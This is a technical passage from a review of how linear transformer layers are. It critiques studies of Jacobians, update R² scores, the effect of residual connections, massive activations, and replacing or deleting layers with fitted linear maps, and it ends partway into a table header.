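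*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) compares J with J − I directly. It measures how much the leading input directions of a Jacobian overlap with its leading output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap for J rises from about 0.04 in an early layer to about 0.70 near the end of the network. With the identity subtracted, it stays below about 0.20 at every layer.

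Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements suggest that the rising symmetry of J merely reflects the identity, although they write that subtracting the identity "rules that out". The sum of the identity and a small matrix turns each direction only slightly, so its leading output directions are close to its leading input directions, which makes it nearly symmetric by this measure. The ratio ‖J − I‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, and they note that the symmetry of J tracks this ratio as the identity comes to dominate.

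The architecture produces a high overlap even before the model has learned anything. In OLMo 3 7B with random weights, the overlap is 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones, and the eigenvalues cluster near 1. Training lowers the overlap to 0.65 in the middle layers and 0.86 in the late ones.

The same ratio gives a rough estimate of how much the identity lowers the approximation error. For small perturbations in random directions, the root-mean-square lengths of J_gδ and Jδ have the same ratio as the Frobenius norms of J_g and J. The response ratio in Llama 3.1 8B should then fall from about 0.96 to about 0.52 with depth. Removing the identity would barely change the relative error where the ratio is highest and would roughly double it where the ratio is lowest. This effect is much smaller than the hundredfold difference between the unexplained shares of the stream and the update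 when ρ = 0.1, partly because R² uses squared errors and partly because a small update can still change a lot when its input changes. Other directions, such as those that ordinary text produces, could have quite different response ratios.

### A measured error for the update alone

Patrawala and colleagues measured the approximation error with the identity removed. They had found that in five of seven model families, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two updates is about −0.2. To study how this works in Llama 3.1 8B, they added αa, a scaled copy of the previous layer's update a, to the next layer's input. They then compared the change in the next layer's update with the change that its Jacobian predicted.

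For |α| up to about 0.1, the error was consistently around 5% across 46 randomly chosen cases. This is good evidence that the update is close to linear over small changes, because the residual connection's copy of the input can't have lowered the error and the perturbation is a scaled version of something the model actually adds. All 46 cases involved a layer that was reversing the previous one, so the result may not apply to other layers or tokens.

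The tests extended to α = ±0.5, where the error would reach about 25% if it kept growing in proportion to the step. That is still much smaller than the error from assuming that the update doesn't change. At larger steps, the approximation seems to break down. When the researchers amplified the preceding update several times over, the reversal began to weaken, whereas a linear response would have kept growing.

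The error for the whole layer could be higher than 5%. For the 50 directions that contribute most to a, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how strongly the next layer's update opposes or reinforces a change along each one. A value of −1 means the update cancels the change along that direction, and 0 means it adds nothing along it. In the layers that reverse their predecessor, many values cluster near −1 and others near 0.5. For a small perturbation along a single direction, any value below −0.5 makes δ + Δg shorter than Δg. Including the identity then raises the relative error, because the update cancels most of the perturbation, which leaves a smaller denominator.

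None of these studies reports the approximation error both with and without the identity. Reporting both would need no extra model runs, since the two errors have the same numerator and δ is known.

### A matrix that is exact at one input

A Jacobian predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly, but multiplying it by the input usually doesn't give the output. Aubry and colleagues use such a product in their discussion to approximate a token's next vector as (I + J_g)x. For a feed-forward block that reads a normalised input, J_gx is nearly zero, so the formula would predict that the block adds almost nothing, however large its real update is.

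Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian of a whole language model by the input embeddings gives a result far from the model's actual output. He then constructed other matrices that reproduce the output almost perfectly. His method relies on each nonlinear step in many current models having the form A(x)·x, an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. The attention weights multiply vectors that are linear in the input, normalisation multiplies the input by a scaling factor, and a gated activation multiplies it by a gate. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes all these multipliers at the values they take, and calculates the Jacobian of the model with them frozen.

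The activation function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) shows the difference between the two kinds of matrix. At x = 2, the sigmoid factor is 0.88, so freezing it gives the linear function 0.88x. The true slope at that point is 1.09, because increasing x also increases the sigmoid factor.

| Calculation | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish itself | 1.76 | 2.86 |
| Frozen multiplier: 0.88x | 1.76 | 2.64 |
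| Slope times input: 1.09x | 2.18 | 3.27 |
| Slope used to predict a change: 1.76 + 1.09(x − 2) | 1.76 | 2.85 |

The frozen multiplier is exact at 2 but predicts the change from 2 to 3 worse than the slope does.

For whole models, Golden's method gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of numerical precision. He showed this for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

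A linear map can match any function exactly at a single non-zero input, so this precision is not evidence that the models are linear. For example, x² can be written as x·x, and freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x, which equals x² only at x = 3 and x = 0. More generally, for any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to f(x). Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's own weights.

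The error is practically zero with or without the copied input, because Golden's method also gives exact matrices for the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block before the model adds them to the residual stream.

Golden says that the matrices differ for every sequence and are accurate only at the input for which he calculated them, not at nearby inputs. The preprint of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) used the term "locally linear", which could suggest otherwise. It also argued that accuracy at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings from a fixed list. But the matrices depend on the whole sequence, so changing one word can change the matrix for every word after it. Getting the matrices for a new text requires first running the model on that text, which already produces the output.

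The matrices can still help explain an output after the fact. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that only a few directions in each matrix matter much, and that some of them correspond to words in the prompt or to plausible next words. Testing for linearity would require applying the matrices computed for one text to a different text and measuring the error.

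## What is left when only the update is scored

A Jacobian describes a layer only near one input. Testing whether a single matrix can describe the layer's own computation across ordinary text requires the update score, which measures how well a matrix predicts U from X. Two 2026 studies calculated such scores for trained language models, and both included GPT-2. One reported about 0.95 at every depth, and the other values from 0.22 to 0.996. Both studies excluded the copied input from what the matrix had to predict, so the disagreement must have other causes.

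### How to score an update

The update is the stream just after a layer's last addition minus the stream just before the layer. The last layer needs extra care, because the model normalises the stream once more before it predicts the next token. A researcher who records the vectors after that step doesn't get the update by subtracting. For example, if the normalisation multiplies every vector by about 0.2, the difference is

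0.2(x + u) − x = −0.8x + 0.2u

If u is half as long as x and no matrix can predict it, the squared lengths of the two terms are 0.64 and 0.01 times that of the input. The supposed update then scores 0.64/0.65 ≈ 0.98, although the real update would score 0.

The researcher should also centre U before dividing the error by ‖U‖². Otherwise, a vector that the layer adds to every token counts as variation the matrix has explained. If this shared vector has a squared length of 9, and the rest of each update is unpredictable with a squared length of 1, a fit that reproduces only the shared vector scores 0.9 without centring and 0 with it.

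Finally, the researcher should fit the matrix on some documents and score it on others, using many more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. Splitting the tokens at random is less reliable, because tokens from the same passage tend to have similar vectors.

### When the skip connection is not a plain copy

Subtracting the input isolates the update only if the skip connection carries the input unchanged. *Transforming Rank* (2026) lists three places where a model can normalise: a sublayer's input, a sublayer's output, and the stream after the addition. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, which *Peri-LN* (2025) writes as x + Norm(F(Norm(x))). The skip connection still carries x unchanged in this design, so subtracting x isolates the update.

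Subtracting the input from the output doesn't isolate the update in the original post-norm design, Norm(x + F(x)), which *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for reviving. The researcher has to record the sum before the normalisation and subtract x from that. A whole layer contains two such steps, and the first one rescales the copy of the input before the second addition, so it's best to score attention and the feed-forward block separately. The identity baseline should also behave differently in these models. *Transforming Rank* shows that normalising after the addition keeps the update's size relative to the copy constant across depth, whereas in the other designs it shrinks.

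Models with several parallel streams need a different subtraction. In *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a layer has the form

x_next = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

Here x holds all the streams, H_res mixes them, H_pre combines them into the single vector that F takes as input, and H_post distributes F's output across the streams. Isolating the update requires subtracting H_res x, because subtracting x would leave in some of the mixing. For example, suppose two unrelated streams, a and b, have equal size, and the mixing turns a into 0.8a + 0.2b. Subtracting a leaves 0.2(b − a), whose squared length is 0.08 times that of a. If F adds something unpredictable with a squared length of 0.01 on the same scale, the result would score 0.08/0.09 ≈ 0.89.

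Xie and colleagues restrict H_res so that each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this design. In the earlier version they build on, the mixing weights partly depend on the input, so H_res x isn't an exactly linear function of x. Scoring F's output against the vector F reads avoids this problem. It also needs fewer tokens, because that vector is only as wide as one stream.

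### Whole layers in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) scores the updates of whole layers, with attention and the feed-forward block together. It reports a score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 at every depth. In Mistral 7B, the score rises from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Salfati concludes that early layers construct features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly.

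He fitted each matrix to 8,192 tokens, only twice Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, so it matters whether he scored the matrices on the same tokens or on new ones. He describes his held-out data as being for perplexity, and writes that the layers are approximately linear "on calibration data". This suggests that he used the same tokens for fitting and scoring. With ordinary least squares, chance would then roughly halve the unexplained share of the update, while scoring on new tokens would roughly double it. Reversing these effects gives the following estimates (layers count from zero, so layer 31 is the last):

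| Mistral layer | Reported score | Corrected, if scored on the same tokens | Corrected, if scored on new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | −0.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.452 | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.580 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.638 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 0.930 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The best matrix can't explain a negative share of the variance, so the reported scores for layers 0 and 5 are too low for an ordinary least-squares fit scored on its own tokens. Chance has less effect at layer 0, where every occurrence of a token has the same input vector, but this doesn't apply to layer 5. Salfati used ridge regression, whose penalty reduces both chance fitting and real fitting, but doesn't report the penalty's strength. A penalty of fixed strength shrinks the fit most where the input vectors are short. The stream's vectors get longer with depth, so using the same penalty for every layer could by itself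 make the scores rise with depth.

The last layer's score is high under either assumption, but the score for layer 15 could correspond to almost anything between 0.16 and 0.79. So the trend across Mistral's layers is weak evidence that they become more linear.

Chance would add less than 0.01 to GPT-2's scores, because its vectors have only 768 dimensions. But the method limits the maximum score. Salfati's matrices can predict the update only along its largest principal directions, and he keeps enough of these to cover 95% of the variance. Even a perfectly linear update would therefore score about 0.95, unless the last direction he kept took the total well above 95%. GPT-2's score is about 0.95 throughout, so its flat profile may partly reflect this limit.

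He also replaced layers with their fitted matrices. Replacing Mistral's last layer raised perplexity on held-out text by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11.3. The replacement had 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million. But replacing five layers in sequence raised perplexity by 151, and the score fell from 0.94 for the first replacement to 0.60 for the fifth.

Salfati attributes this partly to accumulating errors and partly to each replacement changing the inputs to later layers. This is plausible because a matrix fitted to one set of inputs may fit badly on another. But he doesn't say which model he used in the five-layer experiment. If it was Mistral and he worked backwards from the last layer, the score would have fallen anyway, because the unmodified layer 25 scores only 0.64. If it was GPT-2, where all layers start at about 0.95, the fall is much better evidence for his explanation.

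### Feed-forward blocks alone

Whipp scored only the feed-forward blocks. For about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, he recorded the vector each block reads and the vector it adds to the residual stream. For each block, he calculated the exact least-squares fit, including a constant, on the first 80% of the tokens and scored it on the remaining 20%.

| Feed-forward block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
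|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A feed-forward block's output depends only on the token's own vector, so a low score on enough held-out tokens is direct evidence of nonlinearity. The blocks in the middle of GPT-2 score low, so they are strongly nonlinear. The scores neither rise nor fall steadily with depth, and neighbouring blocks can differ greatly.

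The pattern was similar on other kinds of text. When Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, the scores across blocks correlated with the originals at 0.95 to 0.99. Individual scores are less certain. Block 10 of GPT-2 scored 0.67 in the main survey and 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, but averaged 0.43 when he split the text into five parts and held out each in turn.

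He also tested whether the nonlinear part has a simple form. Adding products of pairs of input features to the linear fit typically raised the score by less than 0.01, and by 0.13 at most. This was true even for llama-160m, whose gated feed-forward blocks multiply two vectors. He limited the extra term to rank 16, so the result rules out only a small number of such products.

His exact fits also showed that researchers can underestimate linearity when they train a linear layer by gradient descent, as they often do, instead of solving for the best matrix directly. For GPT-2's block 1, a linear layer scored only 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, although the exact solution scores 0.95. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the input varies little, and the largest and smallest variances here differ by a factor of about 30 million. Whipp estimates that the layer would have needed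 about 50,000 steps. A layer that also included products reached 0.95 within 3,000 steps because its structure was easier to train, so a researcher who stopped there could have concluded that the products were essential. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) also avoids gradient descent for his linear fits, and finds that the damage from replacing feed-forward blocks with them varies widely between models.

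Whipp's test of a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, is harder to interpret. Two of its feed-forward blocks scored only 0.04 to 0.07. The median scores for individual output coordinates were −0.02 and −0.21, so for at least half the coordinates the fit was worse than predicting the average. But TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so if he used 15,000 tokens, as in the main survey, an update with no linear part would score about −0.21 on held-out text. An overall score of 0.05 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.2. The blocks are probably very nonlinear, but a larger sample could give noticeably higher scores.

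When Whipp put the fitted matrices into the models, the scores did not predict how much perplexity rose. Replacing block 0 raised perplexity by 76 points in llama-160m, where the block scored 0.96, but by 2.6 in GPT-2, where it scored 0.79. Replacing block 1 raised it by 1.1 points in GPT-2, where the block scored 0.95, and by 63 in Pythia-160m, where it scored 0.45. In TinyLlama, replacing a block raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, despite the very low scores.

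### A near-perfect score from one token in 128

GPT-2's block 2 has the highest score in Whipp's survey, 0.996. Yet when he scored its 768 output coordinates separately, the median was only 0.16. Both numbers can be right because the overall score is a weighted average:

R² = w₁R₁² + w₂R₂² + … + w₇₆₈R₇₆₈²

R₁² is the score for the first coordinate, and w₁ is that coordinate's share of the update's total variance. If one coordinate has 99.5% of the variance and scores 1, while the others average 0.16, the overall score is 0.996.

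Whipp also calculated each block's *effective rank*, the smallest number of directions that a matrix needs to reach 90% of the full score. For block 2, it is 1. Other blocks with high scores are very different:

| Feed-forward block | Overall score | Median coordinate score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
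| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

Whipp scored only what each block adds, so the skip connection does not affect the results. Pythia's block 0 is close to linear in most coordinates, but GPT-2's block 2 is not.

The large direction probably comes from the first token of each passage. *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that coordinate 447 of GPT-2's stream reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and that a feed-forward block in "layer 2", apparently the same block, causes the rise. Whipp used 128-token passages. If the first token in each receives 3,000 and the others receive roughly zero, the coordinate's variance is about 70,000, which could easily exceed the combined variance of the other 767 coordinates.

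Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found such values in many models. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. They hardly depend on the text. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but fixing them at their average left its perplexity on one dataset unchanged at 5.47. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, so a matrix that predicts their direction well has mostly learned to detect that token.

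It can do this even if the block's computation is strongly nonlinear, because first tokens form one group of similar inputs, the remaining tokens form another, and a straight line can always connect two groups. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) provides evidence that first tokens share a signal regardless of the text. In GPT-2, later tokens directed 56% of their attention to the first position. Replacing that position's encoding (the vector that marks where a token is) with the second position's reduced this to 2%, while erasing the first token's own embedding had almost no effect.

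In Llama-style models, a nonlinear computation creates these values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the feed-forward block roughly squares the component of its input along one direction and multiplies the result by a large number. Suppose the block outputs 1,000z², where z is this component. If z is 0.9 for first tokens and between −0.01 and 0.01 for all others, the output is 810 for first tokens and at most 0.1 for the rest. The line 900z also gives 810 for first tokens, and it scores about 0.995 when one token in 128 is a first token. But for other tokens it gives values of up to 9, which is 90 times the largest correct value for those tokens.

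Most models seem to have at least one layer where this could happen. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations arise in the feed-forward block of a single layer in models of different sizes and families. The skip connection then carries them to later layers. Gemma 2 may be an exception, since the LessWrong post reports that its largest value grows gradually across layers, possibly because the model normalises each sublayer's output.

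Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that one or a few blocks near the end of a model cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. A matrix can easily predict this update, because the large value is already in the input and the block only has to subtract it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues report that massive activations in language models, including Mistral-7B, generally disappear in the last layer. Salfati used passages of 256 tokens. If Mistral's last layer removes a large value from one token per passage, and that value is 30 times as long as an ordinary update, that token accounts for 900/(900 + 255) ≈ 78% of the update's squared length. This could explain much of the rise from 0.64 at layer 25 to 0.93 at layer 31.

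It could also explain part of Whipp's results. In both Pythia-160m and llama-160m, blocks 3 and 11 have high scores and low effective ranks, as one would expect if block 3 created the large values and block 11, the last, removed them. Whipp attributes the low ranks to *outlier features*, coordinates that are large for many tokens. But Mingjie Sun and colleagues found no overlap between outlier features and massive activations in the two Llama 2 models they checked. The distinction matters because leaving out the first tokens removes the influence of massive activations at those tokens, but not that of outlier features.

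One remedy for outlier features is to divide each output coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes the overall score a plain average of the coordinate scores. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recommend standardising this way before comparing token vectors by cosine similarity. They found that one to three coordinates often dominate such comparisons, and that these aren't the ones that most influence the model's predictions. But a plain average gives coordinates that hardly vary as much weight as the others, and a few extreme tokens can still dominate the score within each coordinate. It therefore seems best to report the overall score and the median coordinate score, each with and without the tokens that have massive activations.

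Whipp defends block 2's score of 0.996 as meaningful because replacing the block raises perplexity by only 0.77 points. But his results table gives that figure for block 1.

### Why the two GPT-2 results disagree

Salfati and Whipp measured different things, and most of the differences should have made Salfati's scores lower, not higher.

| | Salfati | Whipp |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Attention and feed-forward block | Feed-forward block |
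| Input | Stream before normalisation | Stream after normalisation |
| Tokens used for the fit | 8,192 | About 12,000 |
| Tokens used for the score | Probably the same ones | Held-out ones |
| Constant | Not removed in the formula | Fitted separately |
| First tokens | 1 in 256 | 1 in 128 |

Including attention should usually lower the score, because attention brings in information from other tokens. Salfati's choice of input should also lower it, because the matrices then have to approximate the normalisation too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes GPT-2's feed-forward blocks as taking the normalised stream as input, so Whipp's matrices start after that step. Scoring on the same tokens used for fitting would raise the score only slightly, with chance taking it from 0.22 to about 0.29 for 768 dimensions and 8,192 tokens.

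A constant shared by all tokens is a more likely explanation. Salfati's printed formula doesn't subtract the mean from the update, so any vector that a layer adds to every token counts as explained variation if the matrix can reproduce it. A matrix without a constant term can reproduce the vector when some input coordinate has nearly the same large value for every token, because it can multiply that coordinate by a scaled copy of the vector. Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates whose averages are far from zero in every transformer they tested, including GPT-2.

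First tokens could also contribute. Salfati found that two directions contain 90% of the stream's variance after block 3 of GPT-2, which is consistent with the stream having a few very long vectors. Whipp's sample had a higher proportion of first tokens, yet his middle blocks scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so the feed-forward updates there can't consist mostly of a predictable change to the first token. The attention updates might, because the first token can attend only to itself.

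We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right. A researcher could find out by changing one thing at a time in Whipp's method. Until then, his scores are better evidence about GPT-2, because they come from exact fits on held-out text and the results are consistent across three kinds of text. Salfati's figure of 0.95 doesn't show that GPT-2's layers are close to linear, since most of its feed-forward blocks are not.

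### Low scores without nonlinearity

A whole layer can also have a low update score even when its computation is linear, because most of what attention brings in from other tokens becomes error in a token-by-token fit.

To see how much this matters, consider a layer that adds a fixed weighted average, with weight a₀ on the token itself and a₁, a₂, … on earlier tokens. If the tokens' vectors are unrelated and equally large, the update score is

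a₀² / (a₀² + a₁² + a₂² + …)

| Attention weights | Update score |
|---|---|
| 1 on the token itself | 1 |
| 0.5 on the token itself, 0.1 on each of five others | 0.83 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens, including itself | 0.10 |
| 1 on the previous token | 0 |

All four layers are exactly linear. Real scores would usually be higher than these, because the vectors of tokens in the same text are related, so each vector partly predicts the others. Heads that attend mostly to the first position may also have little effect. The LessWrong post reports that in GPT-2's middle layers, the vectors that attention reads from that position are unusually short.

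Ran-Milo and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested how GPT-2's first layer transforms the position signal. They compared their prediction with the whole layer's output only at the first position, where attention can't bring in information from other tokens.

The problem is probably worst in a model's first layer, where Salfati found Mistral's lowest score, 0.17. The input there is the token's embedding, which is the same every time the token occurs. Any function of it, however nonlinear, has to predict the same update for "bank" in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Attention makes the updates differ, and it seems to be important at this depth. Salfati found that severely reducing the precision of the attention weights in GPT-2's first layer changed the model's predictions about four times as much as doing the same to the feed-forward weights. His conclusion that early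 layers construct features nonlinearly may be right, but the score of 0.17 is not good evidence for it.

For the first layer, a researcher can average the updates over all occurrences of each token and calculate how much of the total variance these averages explain. With enough occurrences of each token, this is the highest score that any function of the embedding could reach. If it were close to the matrix's score of 0.17, the low score would be due to context rather than nonlinearity.

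In later layers, the same token rarely has the same vector twice, so this check doesn't work. An alternative is to record the attention weights, use them to calculate each head's weighted average of the normalised vectors, and add these averages to the fit as extra inputs. Attention's contribution is an exactly linear function of them, so whatever the matrix still can't predict must come from the feed-forward block. This requires a lot of data, because GPT-2's 12 heads would add 9,216 inputs per token, more than the number of tokens Salfati used. Scoring the feed-forward block separately, as Whipp did, needs much less data.

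## Replacing a layer with a linear map, and the right baseline for it

Someone who believes that layers are close to linear can propose replacing a layer with a matrix and checking whether the model still predicts text well. They would argue that if perplexity hardly rises, the layer is linear for practical purposes, however much of the R² came from the copied input. This is the strongest reply to the charge that residual connections inflate measured linearity, because it tests how well the model predicts text rather than how much variance a linear fit explains.

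The residual connection affects this test too. When researchers replace a layer's update with a fitted map xB, the layer outputs x + xB, so the output still includes the original x. Setting B to zero deletes the layer. If the replacement barely hurts the model's performance, that could mean that B approximates the update well, or that the model hardly needs the update.

### Three costs instead of one

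To separate these explanations, we need to measure how much perplexity rises when we delete the update, as well as when we replace it. Only the difference between the two can be credited to the fitted map. Suppose replacement raises perplexity from 20 to 20.2. If deletion raises it to 20.3, the map prevents a third of the increase, but if deletion raises it to 40, the map prevents 99%.

This recovered share is the practical counterpart of the update score, with deletion as the identity baseline. The match is not exact, because deleting the layer also removes its average update, which centring excludes from the R² calculation. A fitted map with a constant term can restore that average without using the token's vector. The closest counterpart to a centred update score would therefore use as its baseline a model in which the layer adds its average update to every token.

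### Cheap replacements without a deletion baseline

Balogh replaced feed-forward blocks in six language models, one at a time, with a matrix multiplication plus a constant. He fitted each matrix and constant to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other text.

| Model | Cheapest block to replace | Most expensive block to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
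| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Balogh concludes that most feed-forward computation is nearly linear. But he doesn't report the increase when a block's output is removed entirely, so the 0.38% increase could be almost the same as that or far below it. He points out that if a block's output is small relative to the stream, even a highly nonlinear block gives an approximately linear layer. Whipp's low update scores for the middle blocks of the smallest GPT-2 make this explanation more plausible for the larger GPT-2 models, though Whipp didn't test those.

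The 513% increase came from replacing the first block of Pythia-2.8B, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that a linear replacement will do little damage. Without a deletion baseline, though, we can't tell whether the fitted matrix was any better than removing the block. Fitting noise may have added to the damage, because 10,000 tokens are few for vectors with 2,560 dimensions, but it can't be the main cause, since the same method caused an increase of only 1.9% at block 10.

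Balogh also trained a gate, a simple classifier that selects either the full block or the matrix for each token. In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the matrix and raised perplexity by less than 1%. But they were only slightly better than chance at identifying the tokens that needed the full block. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of blocks 2 to 15 for all tokens raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so sending a random 40% of tokens to the matrix should also raise it only slightly, by roughly 0.6% to 1%.

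At 4 of the 23 blocks Balogh tested in GPT-2 Medium, the best gate lowered perplexity, by at most 0.10%. He takes this as a sign that the full blocks overfit. With several gate designs to choose from and 12,000 test tokens, such a small gain could also be chance. A useful control would be a gate that chooses between the full block and no block. If that gate could skip the full block for as many tokens with the same change in perplexity, the matrix would be unnecessary.

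### Removing the most linear layers

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed layers in order of linearity, starting with the most linear, and found that removing a few did little harm. They then replaced the removed layers with linear maps trained to imitate the originals. On WikiText, this raised perplexity less than deletion alone did.

The model can do without these layers' updates, since deleting them does little harm, but this isn't evidence that the updates are linear. The gap between the two curves is evidence that linear maps can do some of what the layers do. Because the researchers trained the maps after fitting them, the gap doesn't show how well the original least-squares fits would have performed.

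Ranking layers by a full-stream score also groups together layers that need different treatment. A score of 0.99 can come from a small update with no linear part (ρ = 0.1) or from a large, almost linear one (ρ = 0.5). Deleting the first layer leaves an error of 1% of the output's variance, and replacing it with a matrix does no better, while deleting the second leaves an error of 25%, which a matrix cuts to 1%. The first is therefore a candidate for deletion and the second for replacement, and ρ is needed to tell them apart.

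### Jumping from an early layer to the last

The identity baseline has been part of this literature since at least *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023). That paper fitted matrices to predict a token's vector at a later layer from its vector at an earlier one, and compared them with passing the earlier vector on unchanged. When the target is the last layer, this baseline is equivalent to deleting every layer in between.

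The matrices were fitted on one token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 3,000 other sentences. The models were a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, which predicts hidden words instead of the next word. The fitted matrices had higher R² than the identity throughout both networks. In BERT, the identity failed completely between most pairs of layers.

The matrices also gave better predictions, measured by how often the shortcut's most likely token matched the full model's. For GPT-2, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with the matrix than with the identity at every starting layer up to the 44th. From early layers, the matrix matched the full model 28% to 45% of the time.

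Yom Din and colleagues conclude that transformers have more linear structure than the residual connection alone can explain. Their evidence is good because they used new text and scored the copy separately. But some of the gain may come from a constant shift. In BERT, every vector they recorded belonged to the placeholder for a hidden word, so these vectors may have had a large average that changed from layer to layer. A baseline that adds the average change to the copied vector would show how much of the gain needs a matrix.

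They also measured the practical benefit by letting the models stop early when confident of a prediction. With a target of 95% agreement with the full model, GPT-2 could skip an average of 3.3 of its 24 layers using the matrices and 1.4 using the identity. For BERT, the figures were 4.8 and 3.5. The fitted matrices therefore account for 1.9 of the skipped layers in GPT-2 and 1.3 in BERT, and the identity accounts for the rest.

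### Deletion and replacement in larger models

Methods for shrinking language models provide more direct comparisons. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed eight consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the last layer before the gap, they multiplied the feed-forward block's output m by a fitted matrix T, so that the layer passes on

y + mT

where y is the stream just before the block's output is added. If T is the identity matrix, this is plain deletion, and their results table labels the deletion baseline "Identity".

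| Eight layers of Llama 3 8B | Perplexity on Lambada | Average accuracy, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.11 | 100% |
| Deleted | 2,217 | 82.5% |
| Replaced, least-squares fit | 20.2 | 89.9% |
| Replaced, fit by cosine similarity | 15.9 | 90.9% |

The least-squares map undoes about 71% of the increase in average prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) caused by deleting the layers, and recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy on six benchmarks. The map clearly does something that copying the input can't, but perplexity is still more than six times that of the intact model, so these eight layers together are not linear for practical purposes.

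A very simple map is enough for much of the recovery. When Shopkhoev and colleagues restricted T to a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each coordinate of m, perplexity was 89. This undid about half of the damage, measured on a logarithmic scale. Perplexity was 701 when they restricted T to a rotation or reflection.

Attention seems especially easy to replace with a linear map, but comparing replacement with deletion changes how to interpret that result. Yom Din and colleagues found that linear substitutes for attention did less harm than substitutes for feed-forward blocks or normalisation, but they did not test deleting attention. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, tested both replacement and deletion. The next table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from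 its initial 70.2%.

| Part of the model | Cost of deletion | Cost of linear replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attention steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 attention steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 12 attention steps | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 16 attention steps | 15.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 4 whole layers | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 8 whole layers | 30.0 | 10.9 | 19.1 |
| 12 whole layers | 26.3 | 19.8 | 6.5 |

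Replacing eight attention steps with matrices barely hurts performance, but deleting eight barely hurts it either, so the result is not evidence that attention is linear. The maps do better than deletion only once deletion hurts performance noticeably. Even then, the difference is not entirely due to the maps. Erdogan and colleagues chose which parts to replace by how well a linear map should fit them, while the deletion method chooses by cosine similarity, so the two columns can refer to different layers.

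### The same layers, with and without a map

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They evaluated about 53,000 shortened versions of four models, both with plain deletion and with the least-squares map from *ReplaceMe*. They removed layers in pairs, so they could test every combination up to a certain number. The table shows perplexity on WikiText after removing eight layers.

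| Model | Intact | Best layers to delete, deleted | The same layers, replaced | Best layers to replace, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
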